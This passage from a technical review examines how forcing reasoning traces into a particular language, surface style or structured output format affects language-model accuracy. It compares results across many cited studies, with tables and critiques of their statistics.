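| R1-Distill, AIME | 46.3 | 97.9 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| R1-Distill, GPQA | 42.3 | 96.6 | 40.3 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill, MGSM | 94.0 | 98.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
| Skywork, AIME | 32.9 | 95.8 | 44.8 | 29.6 |
| Skywork, GPQA | 32.8 | 94.7 | 53.6 | 39.8 |
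| Skywork, MGSM | 83.1 | 98.6 | 75.4 | 71.9 |

R1-Distill-32B's small gain on MGSM is weak evidence that forcing the language does not reduce accuracy on easy questions. The model already complied 94% of the time, so the opening changed the language of only about 5 traces in 100. The other five models lost between 1.6 and 6.8 points on this test. On AIME, the opening changed the language of about half of R1-Distill-32B's traces. If the opening did not affect accuracy on the other traces, accuracy on those that switched fell by about 16 points, almost twice the average loss across all traces.

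Qi and colleagues report that the accuracy loss shrinks as models get larger. On AIME, this is true relative to the models' original accuracy. The two 32-billion-parameter models lost about a third of theirs, and the four smaller models lost between 44% and 52%. It isn't true in percentage points, because the smallest model started at 4.8% and lost only 2.1 points.

Part of the loss may come from the inserted words rather than the language. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar opening on general-knowledge questions in 15 languages. Qwen3-14B's average accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. But its accuracy also fell on English questions, from 77% to 71%, where it reasoned in English with and without the opening. For a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average share of the trace in the question's language rose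 from 24% to 87%, and accuracy rose from 69% to 71%.

This side effect can be large. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) started Qwen3.5-4B's traces with a translation of a phrase the model often uses. On open-ended writing tasks, its average score outside English fell by 12 points, while its English score fell from 90.8 to 57.3. Switching languages can't explain the English drop, and the paper reports that many of the forced traces on such tasks got stuck repeating the same text. On PolyMath, a test of advanced mathematics, accuracy also fell by 12 points outside English but by less than a point in English, so language is a more likely cause there.

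Yong and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same forcing methods in their baseline, but to make the model reason in English. The table shows accuracy on MGSM in percent:

| Model | High-resource languages, English trace | High-resource languages, trace in question's language | Low-resource languages, English trace | Low-resource languages, trace in question's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
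| s1-32B | 91.2 | 90.5 | 80.8 | 73.4 |
| s1-14B | 90.3 | 89.0 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| s1-7B | 86.9 | 84.5 | 53.6 | 44.4 |

Reasoning in the question's language lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.4 points in high-resource languages and by 7.4 to 9.2 points in low-resource ones. These are grade-school problems, so reasoning in French or German could still reduce accuracy much more on AIME.

### Misreading the question and reasoning badly

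A model can get a Swahili question wrong because it misunderstood the Swahili or because it reasons poorly in Swahili. To separate the two, Yong and colleagues ran s1-14B on MGSM with every combination of question language and reasoning language. With both in English, it scored 94.4%. The other combinations, in percent, were as follows for four languages:

| Language | English question, trace in this language | Question in this language, English trace | Both in this language |
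|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 84.0 | 59.6 | 44.4 |
| Telugu | 84.0 | 60.0 | 54.4 |
| Thai | 94.8 | 89.2 | 86.4 |
| French | 94.8 | 88.4 | 88.0 |

Accuracy fell 10 points when only the trace was changed from English to Swahili, and 35 points when only the question was. Most of the gap between English and Swahili therefore comes from difficulty understanding the question. Requiring a Swahili trace for a Swahili question lowers accuracy by another 15 points. For Swahili and Telugu, translating the question well into English would help far more than any choice of reasoning language.

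Zhao and colleagues took the reasoning trace that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had written for a question in one language, placed it after the same question in another language, and had the model answer immediately. Accuracy on Telugu questions rose from a little under 30% to 87% with traces from the Chinese versions, while accuracy on Chinese questions fell from about 88% to 40% with traces from the Telugu versions.

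The model can evidently answer a Telugu question once it has a good trace, so most of the failure happens while it writes the trace. But it may have copied the answer without understanding the Telugu, since the Chinese trace already contains an interpretation of the question and usually the answer.

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that models also have trouble reading traces back in some languages. They machine-translated the Swahili and Telugu traces into English, then gave them to the model again. Accuracy was usually higher than with the original traces, although the reasoning was supposed to be the same. In terms of Levy and colleagues' whiteboard, the notes hold the same information, but the model reads them less reliably in some languages. The translation software may also have raised accuracy by cleaning up some garbled passages.

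Errors in a trace can affect the answer more often outside English. When Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of R1-Distill-32B's traces, the model's answer matched the false number in 12% of cases in English and 60% in Swahili.

### Traces that mix languages

A single-language rule can also prevent useful switching between languages. QwQ-32B-Preview often used English technical terms in Chinese traces. To test whether this helped, Li and colleagues masked English words while the model solved MATH-500 problems in Chinese. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 points (p = 0.0017). On fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, the same mask raised accuracy. Li and colleagues think the model has seen more of this material in Chinese, so switching to English lowered its accuracy.

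Li and colleagues conclude that language mixing is a deliberate strategy, but their results don't establish this. The mask also blocks English phrases that the model routinely uses, such as "Final Answer", and forces it to continue with less probable tokens. They acknowledge that the mask itself may have lowered accuracy. They also found that when the model got stuck and switched completely to English, it often failed anyway.

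The researchers trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activity whether switching languages would help. Using its predictions to block or force switches raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the entrance-examination problems. The standard deviations across five splits of the data were 1.0 and 2.1 points, so the benefit is small and uncertain.

Wang and colleagues found that accuracy depended more on reasoning in a language the model handles well than on mixing languages. They used masks to control which scripts three DeepSeek models could use in their reasoning traces on logic puzzles. For Hindi puzzles, allowing only the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to unconstrained reasoning, while Hindi's own script gave the lowest accuracy. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters did no better than allowing one script, which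 suggests that mixing was not the source of the benefit.

Mixed traces can still help when the second language preserves details of the question. Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, trained two models on reasoning traces in English, in Korean, or in a mixture. They then tested them on Korean language and culture, mathematics, and a broad set of examination questions, all in Korean. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

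| Model and test | English traces | Korean traces | Mixed traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, language and culture | 50.3 | 40.6 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, mathematics | 48.1 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B, examinations | 52.2 | 42.5 | 53.0 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, language and culture | 66.2 | 67.2 | 74.6 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, mathematics | 60.5 | 31.8 | 57.4 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, examinations | 64.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 |

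The mixed traces gave the best result in five of the six comparisons, though each figure comes from a single evaluation and the gains on the examination questions are under a point. Mathematics scores were 22 to 29 points lower with Korean-only traces than with English ones.

The "mixed" traces are mostly English. Son and colleagues kept only traces in which Korean made up 5% to 20% of the characters, mainly in names, quotations and key terms. The s1 models similarly quote the question. This format may prevent mistranslation, but a user who reads only Korean still couldn't follow the reasoning.

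### Rewards for staying in one language

DeepSeek tried to reduce language mixing in R1 by adding a language-consistency reward for traces that stay in the target language. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both cite DeepSeek's finding that the reward lowered performance, but neither states by how much. Wang and colleagues still found mixing in R1's traces. They also cite an experiment on logic puzzles in which responses without mixing were more accurate, so the effect may depend on the task.

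*Cross-lingual Collapse* compares training a small Llama model on GSM8K problems in Ukrainian with and without a language-consistency reward. With this reward, the traces stayed in Ukrainian, but accuracy improved noticeably less than with a reward for correct answers alone.

Such a reward can also fail to change the language. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, briefly trained Qwen3-8B on Japanese traces and then rewarded it for reasoning in Japanese. Only 6 of 192 traces contained Japanese after 4,000 training steps, and the count was the same after 15,000. A version of the model with extra pretraining on Japanese text switched completely to Japanese within a few hundred steps. A reward for Japanese has little effect if the model almost never produces a Japanese trace for training to reinforce.

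The same mechanism may explain why reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model reason in English again. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) first trained a Qwen model on Greek traces until it reasoned in Greek on about 98% of Greek questions. They then rewarded it for accuracy alone, and it still reasoned in Greek 98% of the time. After the Greek training, the model probably wrote too few English traces on Greek questions for reinforcement learning to reinforce them.

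### Whether training can remove the cost

If models reason badly in a language because they have seen few long derivations in it, training on such derivations should reduce the loss. Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonXL*, ran this test in four European languages. They translated about 2.5 million English examples, including the reasoning traces, and trained two small models on them. They followed this supervised training with reinforcement learning that rewarded both correct answers and the target language. The table shows average accuracy on six tests, in percent:

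| Model and language | Before, reasoning in English | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B, German | 63.5 | 55.8 | 63.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B, Italian | 64.9 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B, Spanish | 66.0 | 62.5 | 63.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B, French | 64.5 | 60.9 | 61.8 |
| OpenThinker3-7B, German | 59.9 | 42.6 | 60.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B, Italian | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.7 |
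| OpenThinker3-7B, Spanish | 69.9 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| OpenThinker3-7B, French | 67.9 | 45.4 | 58.7 |

After reinforcement learning, every trace was in the target language. In German and Italian, both models matched or exceeded their original scores. In Spanish, SmolLM3 recovered 0.5 of the 3.5 points it had lost, and OpenThinker3 recovered 5.9 of 18.2. In French, SmolLM3 recovered about a quarter of its loss and OpenThinker3 about three-fifths. These figures don't support Gurgurov and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss in Spanish and French.

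Losses on reasoning tasks were also larger than the averages suggest. On the three of the six tests that cover mathematics and science, OpenThinker3 ended 3 to 4 points below its original score in German and Italian, 15 below in French and 21 below in Spanish. Its overall gains in German and Italian came from reading comprehension and general knowledge.

Extra training could account for some of the recovery too. SmolLM3 improved by 2.7 points on English tests after supervised training on the English version of the data. A fairer baseline would be an English-reasoning model given the same training.

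Mofakhami and colleagues trained two versions of a 3.35-billion-parameter model on the same material, one with all the reasoning traces in English and one with traces in 45 languages. When mathematics questions were in other languages, the first version still reasoned almost entirely in English. The second used the question's language in more than 93% of its traces on every benchmark. Its accuracy was at most about 3 points lower than the first version's on five of the six benchmarks, but on PolyMath it scored 11.1%, compared with 18.6% for the first. The two were almost equal on PolyMath questions in English, so the multilingual training hadn't weakened the model's mathematics in general.

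The loss on hard mathematics could reflect a shortage of examples. For most languages, the model was trained on fewer than 5,000 translated traces, compared with about two million in English. In smaller experiments, training on more languages made the model reason more often in languages for which it had no training traces, without lowering accuracy. Qwen3.5-4B, when forced to start with a fixed opening, was slightly more accurate than the trained model in the best-resourced languages, but more than 25 points less accurate in the group of languages with the least text on the web.

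Jinnai's Japanese model reasoned in Japanese on every benchmark, even when the question was in English. It was competitive with English-reasoning models on most of the English tests but scored lower than they did on the Japanese versions of GPQA and PolyMath. The comparison may favor Jinnai's model, because all the models were limited to 4,096 tokens and Jinnai had trained only this one with a penalty for exceeding that limit. On one biology question, its trace had about a seventh as many characters as Qwen3-8B's.

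Reasoning in Japanese didn't improve judgements about Japanese culture either. The model scored 86.7% on everyday moral questions from Japan and 85.8% on a test of cultural bias, while the model it was built from scored 88.3% and 97.9%. Jinnai thinks the training data, mostly mathematics, code and logic, may have weakened the model's social judgement.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek experiments show how easily a study can misjudge the effect of requiring a language. Their model at first seemed to lose 17.5 points when it reasoned in Greek instead of English, but the English test had an easier mix of questions. When they used the same questions and held the answer language constant, the difference was 1.4 points, or 0.65 standard errors, though a real difference of a few points is still possible.

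They also trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. A difference of several points between single training runs can therefore be due to chance. Gurgurov and colleagues averaged five test runs of each model, which reduces noise in the answers but not variation between training runs.

Formatting errors added to the apparent loss. On Greek mathematics questions, the released Qwen model scored 83.3%, compared with 92.9% for the original model reasoning mostly in English. The released model often left out the final answer line that the grading program looked for. Among responses that included the line, the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%. These responses may come from easier questions, so the comparison doesn't prove that the two models reason equally well. After reinforcement learning, the share of responses without the line fell from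 24% to 2.5%.

### Languages that need more tokens

Reasoning in a language other than English can use more tokens even when accuracy stays the same, because tokenizers usually split words in less common languages into more pieces than English words. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that Greek needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in the three model families they tested. An 8,000-token limit therefore allows about as many words in a Greek trace as a 3,300-token limit allows in an English one. If a study gives both languages the same limit, truncation may look like poor reasoning.

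The script is only part of the reason. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, yet Yong and colleagues found that s1-14B needed about 3.5 times as much computation to reason in Swahili as in French on the same problems. Across eleven reasoning languages, longer traces were associated with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.81). Tokenization probably explains much of the extra length, but models may also write more when they struggle. Mofakhami and colleagues found that long forced traces contained more repetition.

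Shorter reasoning can offset the extra tokens. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek version of Qwen used a median of 586 tokens per trace, down from 1,788 for the original, because it wrote far fewer words. Their Greek version of gpt-oss-20b used 640 tokens, up from 396, because the original model's reasoning was already brief.

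## Requiring a surface style

A surface style rule might require a model to write its reasoning in capitals, avoid commas, end with a set phrase or wrap the reasoning in JSON. Such rules leave most of the words in a reasoning trace unchanged, whereas a required language replaces them all. If a trace mainly stores partial results, surface style rules should reduce accuracy only slightly, unless the unfamiliar style itself makes the model reason worse. Researchers know little about which happens, mainly because models rarely obey the rules.

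### Rules that models ignore

Each of the 300 items in the ReasonIF benchmark pairs a question, from grade-school mathematics up to AIME and graduate-level science, with one of six instructions about the trace. Four of these concern surface style: capitals only, no commas, JSON formatting, and a closing disclaimer such as "THIS ANALYSIS WAS CREATED BY AI". The other two set a language or a word limit. Kwon and colleagues tested six open-weight reasoning models and found average compliance of 15.6% in the trace, against 57.3% in the main response.

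No model ever followed the instructions for capitals or JSON in its reasoning trace, although gpt-oss-120b followed the JSON instruction in 75% of its main responses. When told to reason about 10 + 5 in fewer than five words, DeepSeek-R1 began its trace by discussing the word limit.

Some of the 15.6% is accidental. The requested language is English in 14 of the 52 language items, and about a fifth of unconstrained traces would meet the word limit anyway. A model that always thought in English and ignored every instruction could comply on about 14 + 0.2 × 53 ≈ 25 of the 300 items, or 8%.

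The evidence that models comply less on harder questions is limited. The correlation between compliance and accuracy averaged 0.78, but each model's correlation comes from only five points, one per question source. Hard questions also lead to longer traces, which have more chances to break a rule. Adjusting for length reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.39 to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1, but barely changed it for three of the other four models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that no frontier model tested complied more than 15.4% of the time.

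With compliance this low, the results are weak evidence about whether following the instructions reduces accuracy. Kwon and colleagues ran the questions without an instruction only to set the word limits, and they report no free-form accuracy for comparison.

### When training made a model comply

A fine-tuning experiment in the same study comes closer to measuring a cost. Kwon and colleagues collected responses from gpt-oss-20b to a set of multilingual chat prompts, rewrote the traces to obey the six instructions, and trained the model on the results. They then tested it on ReasonIF:

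| Training examples | Compliance rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 238 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 953 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

On 300 questions, the first fall in accuracy amounts to about 12 questions and the full fall to about 27. Kwon and colleagues don't report how many individual questions changed from right to wrong, so McNemar's test can't be run. Treating the scores as independent samples gives a z of about 1.1 for the first fall and 2.5 for the full fall, so the first could easily be due to chance. The full fall probably isn't, although it comes from a single training run.

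Kwon and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the training prompts and the test questions. On this view, the model overfitted to chat prompts and became worse at mathematics and science, regardless of the style of its traces. Alternatively, writing in the required styles may itself lower accuracy. If that caused the whole loss, and only in the newly compliant traces, accuracy on those traces would have fallen by about 27 points (9 / 33).

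An effect that large is more plausible for the word limit than for missing commas, since the researchers cut some training traces short to meet the limit. They report accuracy only for all six instructions together, so shorter reasoning or a change of language may account for part of the loss. The amount of training and the compliance rate also rose together, so either could explain the results in the table's three rows.

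Formatting choices in the training data could also do damage unrelated to style. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-R1-8B on chemistry answers that had no reasoning traces. When the training examples included an empty thinking section, 71% of the model's responses to chemistry questions still had a valid trace, compared with none when the examples left the section out.

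An experimenter could separate the explanations by training a second copy of gpt-oss-20b on the same prompts for the same number of steps, but with the traces as the model originally wrote them. If this copy also fell to 0.68, the training data would explain the loss, whereas if it stayed at 0.77, the cause would be the rewriting of the traces. Testing both copies with and without the instructions would show whether writing in the style caused the harm or training had lastingly damaged the model. The experimenter would need a separate result for each instruction, because a closing phrase comes after the reasoning is finished, while capitals change almost every token.

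The closest existing evidence comes from Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, who trained Qwen3-32B on the same six kinds of instruction. They measured its accuracy with the instructions removed, on the ReasonIF questions and on 400 olympiad-level problems. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Traces used for training | ReasonIF questions | Olympiad problems |
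|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 61 |
| The model's own, with small corrections | 96.9 | 61 |
| GPT-5's | 94 | 43 |

Imitating GPT-5 lowered accuracy on the olympiad problems by 18 points, while training on the model's own corrected traces did not lower it. So learning from restyled traces doesn't necessarily make a model worse at mathematics. The result fits Kwon and colleagues' explanation, because the training prompts came from the same sources as the ReasonIF questions. But Yakovleva and colleagues removed the instructions before measuring accuracy, so their figures don't include any loss from writing in capitals or without commas.

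### What a trace must preserve

Another way to estimate the cost of a style is to find out which properties of a trace accuracy depends on. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, then repeated the training with damaged versions. Some versions changed the content of the steps, and others changed their order or removed them. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks:

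| Training traces | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| All words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

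(The paper gives 56.7% for the original model, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

Training on traces with wrong answers helped the model almost as much as training on correct ones. Most of the 3.2-point difference between the two comes from AIME, where it amounts to three problems out of 30. Shuffling the steps removed most of the benefit of training. More than 92% of the resulting model's responses opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Replacing steps with ones from other problems did even more harm, and shortening can't explain that harm because the traces stayed at about their original length.

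Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. Their claim about structure is well supported, but the claim about content holds only up to a point, since performance collapsed when the digits were fully random. The experiment also altered the examples a model learned from, not the reasoning it wrote while solving a problem, and a model trained on traces with bad arithmetic may still do its own arithmetic correctly. The results are therefore encouraging but indirect evidence that models can follow a surface style without losing accuracy, because capitals and missing commas leave the order of the steps and the links between them intact.

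A study of mazes seems to contradict the finding about structure. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained a small transformer from scratch to find paths through mazes. Its training traces recorded how A-star, a standard search algorithm, explored each maze. In a second version, they swapped the traces between mazes, so every trace described the wrong one. They later repeated the test with Qwen3-8B, a model that had already learned from ordinary text. The table shows the percentage of correct paths for models trained on one type of maze:

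| Model and test mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, same type | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| From scratch, long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| From scratch, open caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, same type | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, open caves | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

The model trained from scratch did about as well with irrelevant traces as with correct ones, and far better than with none. Its own traces were never valid for the maze it was solving. In smaller experiments, mixing correct and swapped traces gave lower accuracy than using either kind alone, which led Valmeekam and colleagues to suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. They also speculate that the extra tokens may help by making a problem look more like the training data, even if a person can't interpret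 them.

They describe the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with this, but the numbers in their table suggest otherwise. Accuracy was slightly lower with swapped traces than with no traces on two types of maze, and much lower on the third. Correct traces raised accuracy by 21 points on mazes with long corridors. For models already trained on ordinary text, which are the ones developers use, a trace apparently does need to be about the problem being solved.

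Evidence from question answering is mixed. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) used tasks that required finding the relevant fact in a passage, with traces that named the type of question and the fact. On questions about overlapping events, Qwen3-1.7B scored 52.9% after training on correct traces and 63.9% after training on incorrect ones. On questions from a search engine, it scored higher with correct traces, at 26.3% compared with 20.3%. But on two of the three sets of questions, including the one about overlapping events, this model scored above 60% without any trace. These tasks require the model to store little intermediate work, so they are a poor test of whether the content of that work matters.

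### Training for legibility

Developers usually require a tidy style to help human readers, but the best traces for training a model may be hard to read. Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned four models on DeepSeek-R1's long traces, on summaries or explanations of them, or on short traces generated by rules. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. Yet 100 participants, each shown only one kind of trace, rated R1's lowest. R1's traces scored 3.31 out of 5 for how well they explained the answer, compared with 4.86 for the rule-based traces.

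This doesn't show that clarity itself lowers accuracy, because the 100-word limit on the summaries also removed much of the working.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained directly for legibility. They first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school problems. It became accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to check. They then trained a smaller model, the verifier, to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, and rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. They also had the larger model write convincing wrong solutions so the verifier would learn to catch real errors.

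People judged the resulting correct solutions more accurately, but the model solved fewer problems than the version trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the model's accuracy as 60%, compared with 80% for the version trained only for correctness.

The drop in accuracy may come from training one model to do two jobs. Kim and Lee trained a Llama-2 model only to solve problems, then trained a second copy to translate the first model's solutions into a form that a small verifier could check. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. A single model trained for both goals scored 22.3%.

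The translator's accuracy is close to the solver's largely because training penalized the translator for changing the answer. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They suggest that the single model may also have lost accuracy because it had no chain of thought before its checkable solution. If so, part of the loss came from a lack of room to reason rather than from the requirement to be clear.

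Rewarding well-organized reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy either. *TRACE* (2026) scores a chain of thought on whether it contains the elements of a sound argument. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached 77.9% when trained with rewards for accuracy and length, and 84.7% when argument structure was also rewarded. This result isn't directly comparable with the legibility tax, because researchers define legibility differently. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes definitions based on what a weaker model can check from those based on whether a person can follow the trace. Rewarding argument structure also changes the reasoning itself, so a rule about capitals or commas can't be expected to bring the same benefit.

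## Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

A model can finish its solution in ordinary text and then put the result into the required format. Kim and Lee's translator kept almost all of its solver's accuracy this way. For data formats, a developer can do this with a second call, a reasoning trace, or a grammar that turns on partway through the response. These methods usually recover much of the lost accuracy, but some of the reported gains come from answers that are easier to grade. The formatting step can also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

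### Two-pass generation

In two-pass generation, the first call contains the question and no mention of a format. The second contains the question, the first answer and the format instructions, and the model rewrites its answer. Lee and colleagues compared this with answering directly in the format, using six open-weight models, three benchmarks and four formats. Two passes were significantly more accurate in 42 of the 72 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 2, with an average improvement of 6.8 points. The table shows the average change from free-form accuracy, in points, with thinking off:

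| Model | GPQA, one pass | GPQA, two passes | MATH-500, one pass | MATH-500, two passes | ZebraLogic, one pass | ZebraLogic, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −6 | +1 | −7 | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5 | +7 | −8 | −1 | −11 | +1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −2 | +8 | −5 | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −5 | +4 | −7 | +1 | −4 | +2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | +3 | +4 | −10 | 0 | −6 | +1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −8 | −7 | −6 | +1 | +1 | +5 |

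On MATH-500, the second pass removed almost the entire loss for every model. On GPQA, it barely helped Nemotron, but four of the other five models, all except Qwen3-32B, scored 4 to 8 points above free form. Reformatting alone can't make a finished answer more accurate, but the second call also sees the question, so the model may have corrected some answers or chosen an option where its first response had not clearly settled on one. The 6.8-point average probably includes some of this extra help.

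Two passes also helped with writing. When Qwen3-32B wrote directly in LaTeX, its quality score fell by 6.8 points, but when it wrote freely and then converted the text, the score fell by only 0.5. The same method reduced Qwen3-8B's loss from 13.7 points to 6.1.

The method works for function calls too. Fan let GPT-4o-mini reason in one turn and submit its answer through a function in the next. It scored 59% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 60% in free form and 10% when it had to call the function immediately.

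### Adding a mask to the second pass

A second pass guarantees valid output only if the decoder enforces the format. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call this combination draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes an unconstrained draft, then generates the structured answer under a grammar with the draft in its context.

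They explain this using the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step, which they call the feasible mass, α. They measure the distortion from masking as log(1/α) and add it up over the output. Suppose a model is about to write "The answer is" and gives an opening brace a probability of 0.01. If the brace is the only permitted token, the distortion is log(100), or about 4.6. If a finished draft raises that probability to 0.9, the distortion falls to about 0.1. When the software generates several drafts, it can keep the one that leads to the least total distortion.

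A simpler explanation is that the draft lets the model reason before it answers. In one example from Reddy and colleagues, the model must find x if 3(2x − 1) = 81, and the schema has only an answer field. With a mask alone, the model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. After writing a draft, it correctly answered 14. The masking proof also shows that a low α does not by itself make a correct, valid answer less likely. Reddy and colleagues did not test a draft without reasoning, which would have separated the two explanations.

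Across six models and four benchmarks, drafting raised average accuracy under a mask from 32.9% to 43.5%. The largest gains were on GSM8K, where a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 49.4% to 73.9% and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 15.2% to 39.0%. On MATH-500, Reddy and colleagues also report free-form accuracy, so it is possible to see how much of the loss the method recovered:

| Model | Free form (%) | Mask only (%) | Draft, then mask (%) | Share of loss recovered (%) |
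|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 15.0 | 38.2 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 46.8 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4 | 43.6 | 52.8 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2 | 28.6 | 35.0 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0 | 47.6 | 58.6 | 39 |

The two strongest models still scored 17 to 19 points lower than in free form, although their drafts should have been about as accurate as their free-form answers. Either the second step changed many correct answers, or the grader marked correct expressions wrong when they were in JSON.

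In the same test, mentioning the schema in the prompt lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points, and the mask lowered it by another 9 to 28. Lee and colleagues found only a small effect from the mask. If Reddy and colleagues used an answer-only schema here, as in their example, that would explain the conflict, because the mask would stop the model from writing out its working first, which it can still do when the schema is only in the prompt.

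Reddy and colleagues also say that their method gains more from repeated attempts than plain masking does, but their figures show the reverse. On GSM8K, a majority vote over 13 attempts raised accuracy from 78% to 83% with drafts and from 64% to 73% with masking alone.

The mask itself adds little accuracy once the reasoning is finished. In their study of constraint types, Nguyen and colleagues had a second model convert finished reasoning from a last-letter task into JSON. Using the mask during this conversion raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 points, partly because the schema required exactly four letters.

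### A thinking section before the structured answer

A reasoning model can reason first and format its answer afterwards in one call if the grammar applies only after the reasoning trace, as it does in vLLM. Anthropic's structured outputs likewise apply to Claude's response text.

OpenAI and Google also return the structured answer separately from the model's reasoning. Both companies withhold the raw trace, so a developer can't directly check whether the grammar constrains it, but the number of reasoning tokens is indirect evidence. If an answer-only schema also applied to the trace, that number would drop sharply when the developer turned the schema on.

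Lee and colleagues left the reasoning trace unconstrained, although the prompt still asked for the format. Turning thinking on made structured answers significantly more accurate in 43 of 72 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 11. The average gain was 9.2 points, but this overstates how much thinking reduces the harm from the format, because thinking also improves free-form answers. Qwen3-32B's free-form score on MATH-500, for example, rose from 84.4% to 93.7%. With thinking on for both structured and free-form answers, which is a fairer comparison, a required format lowered no model's average accuracy on any benchmark by more than about 3 points.

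Eight of the 11 losses were on ZebraLogic, where the two OLMo models were the only ones that did worse on average with thinking. The limit of 8,192 tokens per call may be the cause. OLMo 3 7B's free-form accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 69.3% to 51.7% with thinking on, which suggests that it often ran out of tokens.

Thinking did not prevent the loss of writing quality in LaTeX. Qwen3-32B lost 8.4 points with thinking and 6.8 without it, and gpt-5-nano's loss grew from 4.8 points to 7.9. A model can solve a mathematics problem in its trace before formatting the answer, but an essay's quality depends on its sentences, which the model still has to write in LaTeX.

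There is less evidence for the strongest commercial models. Fan turned on extended thinking for Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 AIME problems, and its score when answering in JSON rose from 91.0% to 94.7%. Fan reports a remaining loss of 2.3 points, or three problems, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

### Switching within one response

An ordinary model can also reason first and format afterwards in a single response. Fan's delayed-structure prompt simply asks for this, with "Phase 1: THINK" followed by "Phase 2: FORMAT". On hard mathematics problems, accuracy in percent was as follows:

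| Model | Free form | Reasoning inside heavy JSON | Reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0 | 54.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 42.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6 | 37.4 | 56.7 |

Haiku regained about 80% of its loss and GPT-4o-mini about 87%. Fan takes this as evidence that formatting and reasoning compete when a model does both at once. However, the delayed prompt is only 522 characters, less than a third the length of the heavy JSON prompt, so it can't include all the same requirements. Fan's light schema puts the reasoning inside JSON, yet Haiku scored about 8 points higher with it than with the delayed prompt, and GPT-4o-mini about 2 points higher. Simplifying the schema may have helped as much as postponing it.

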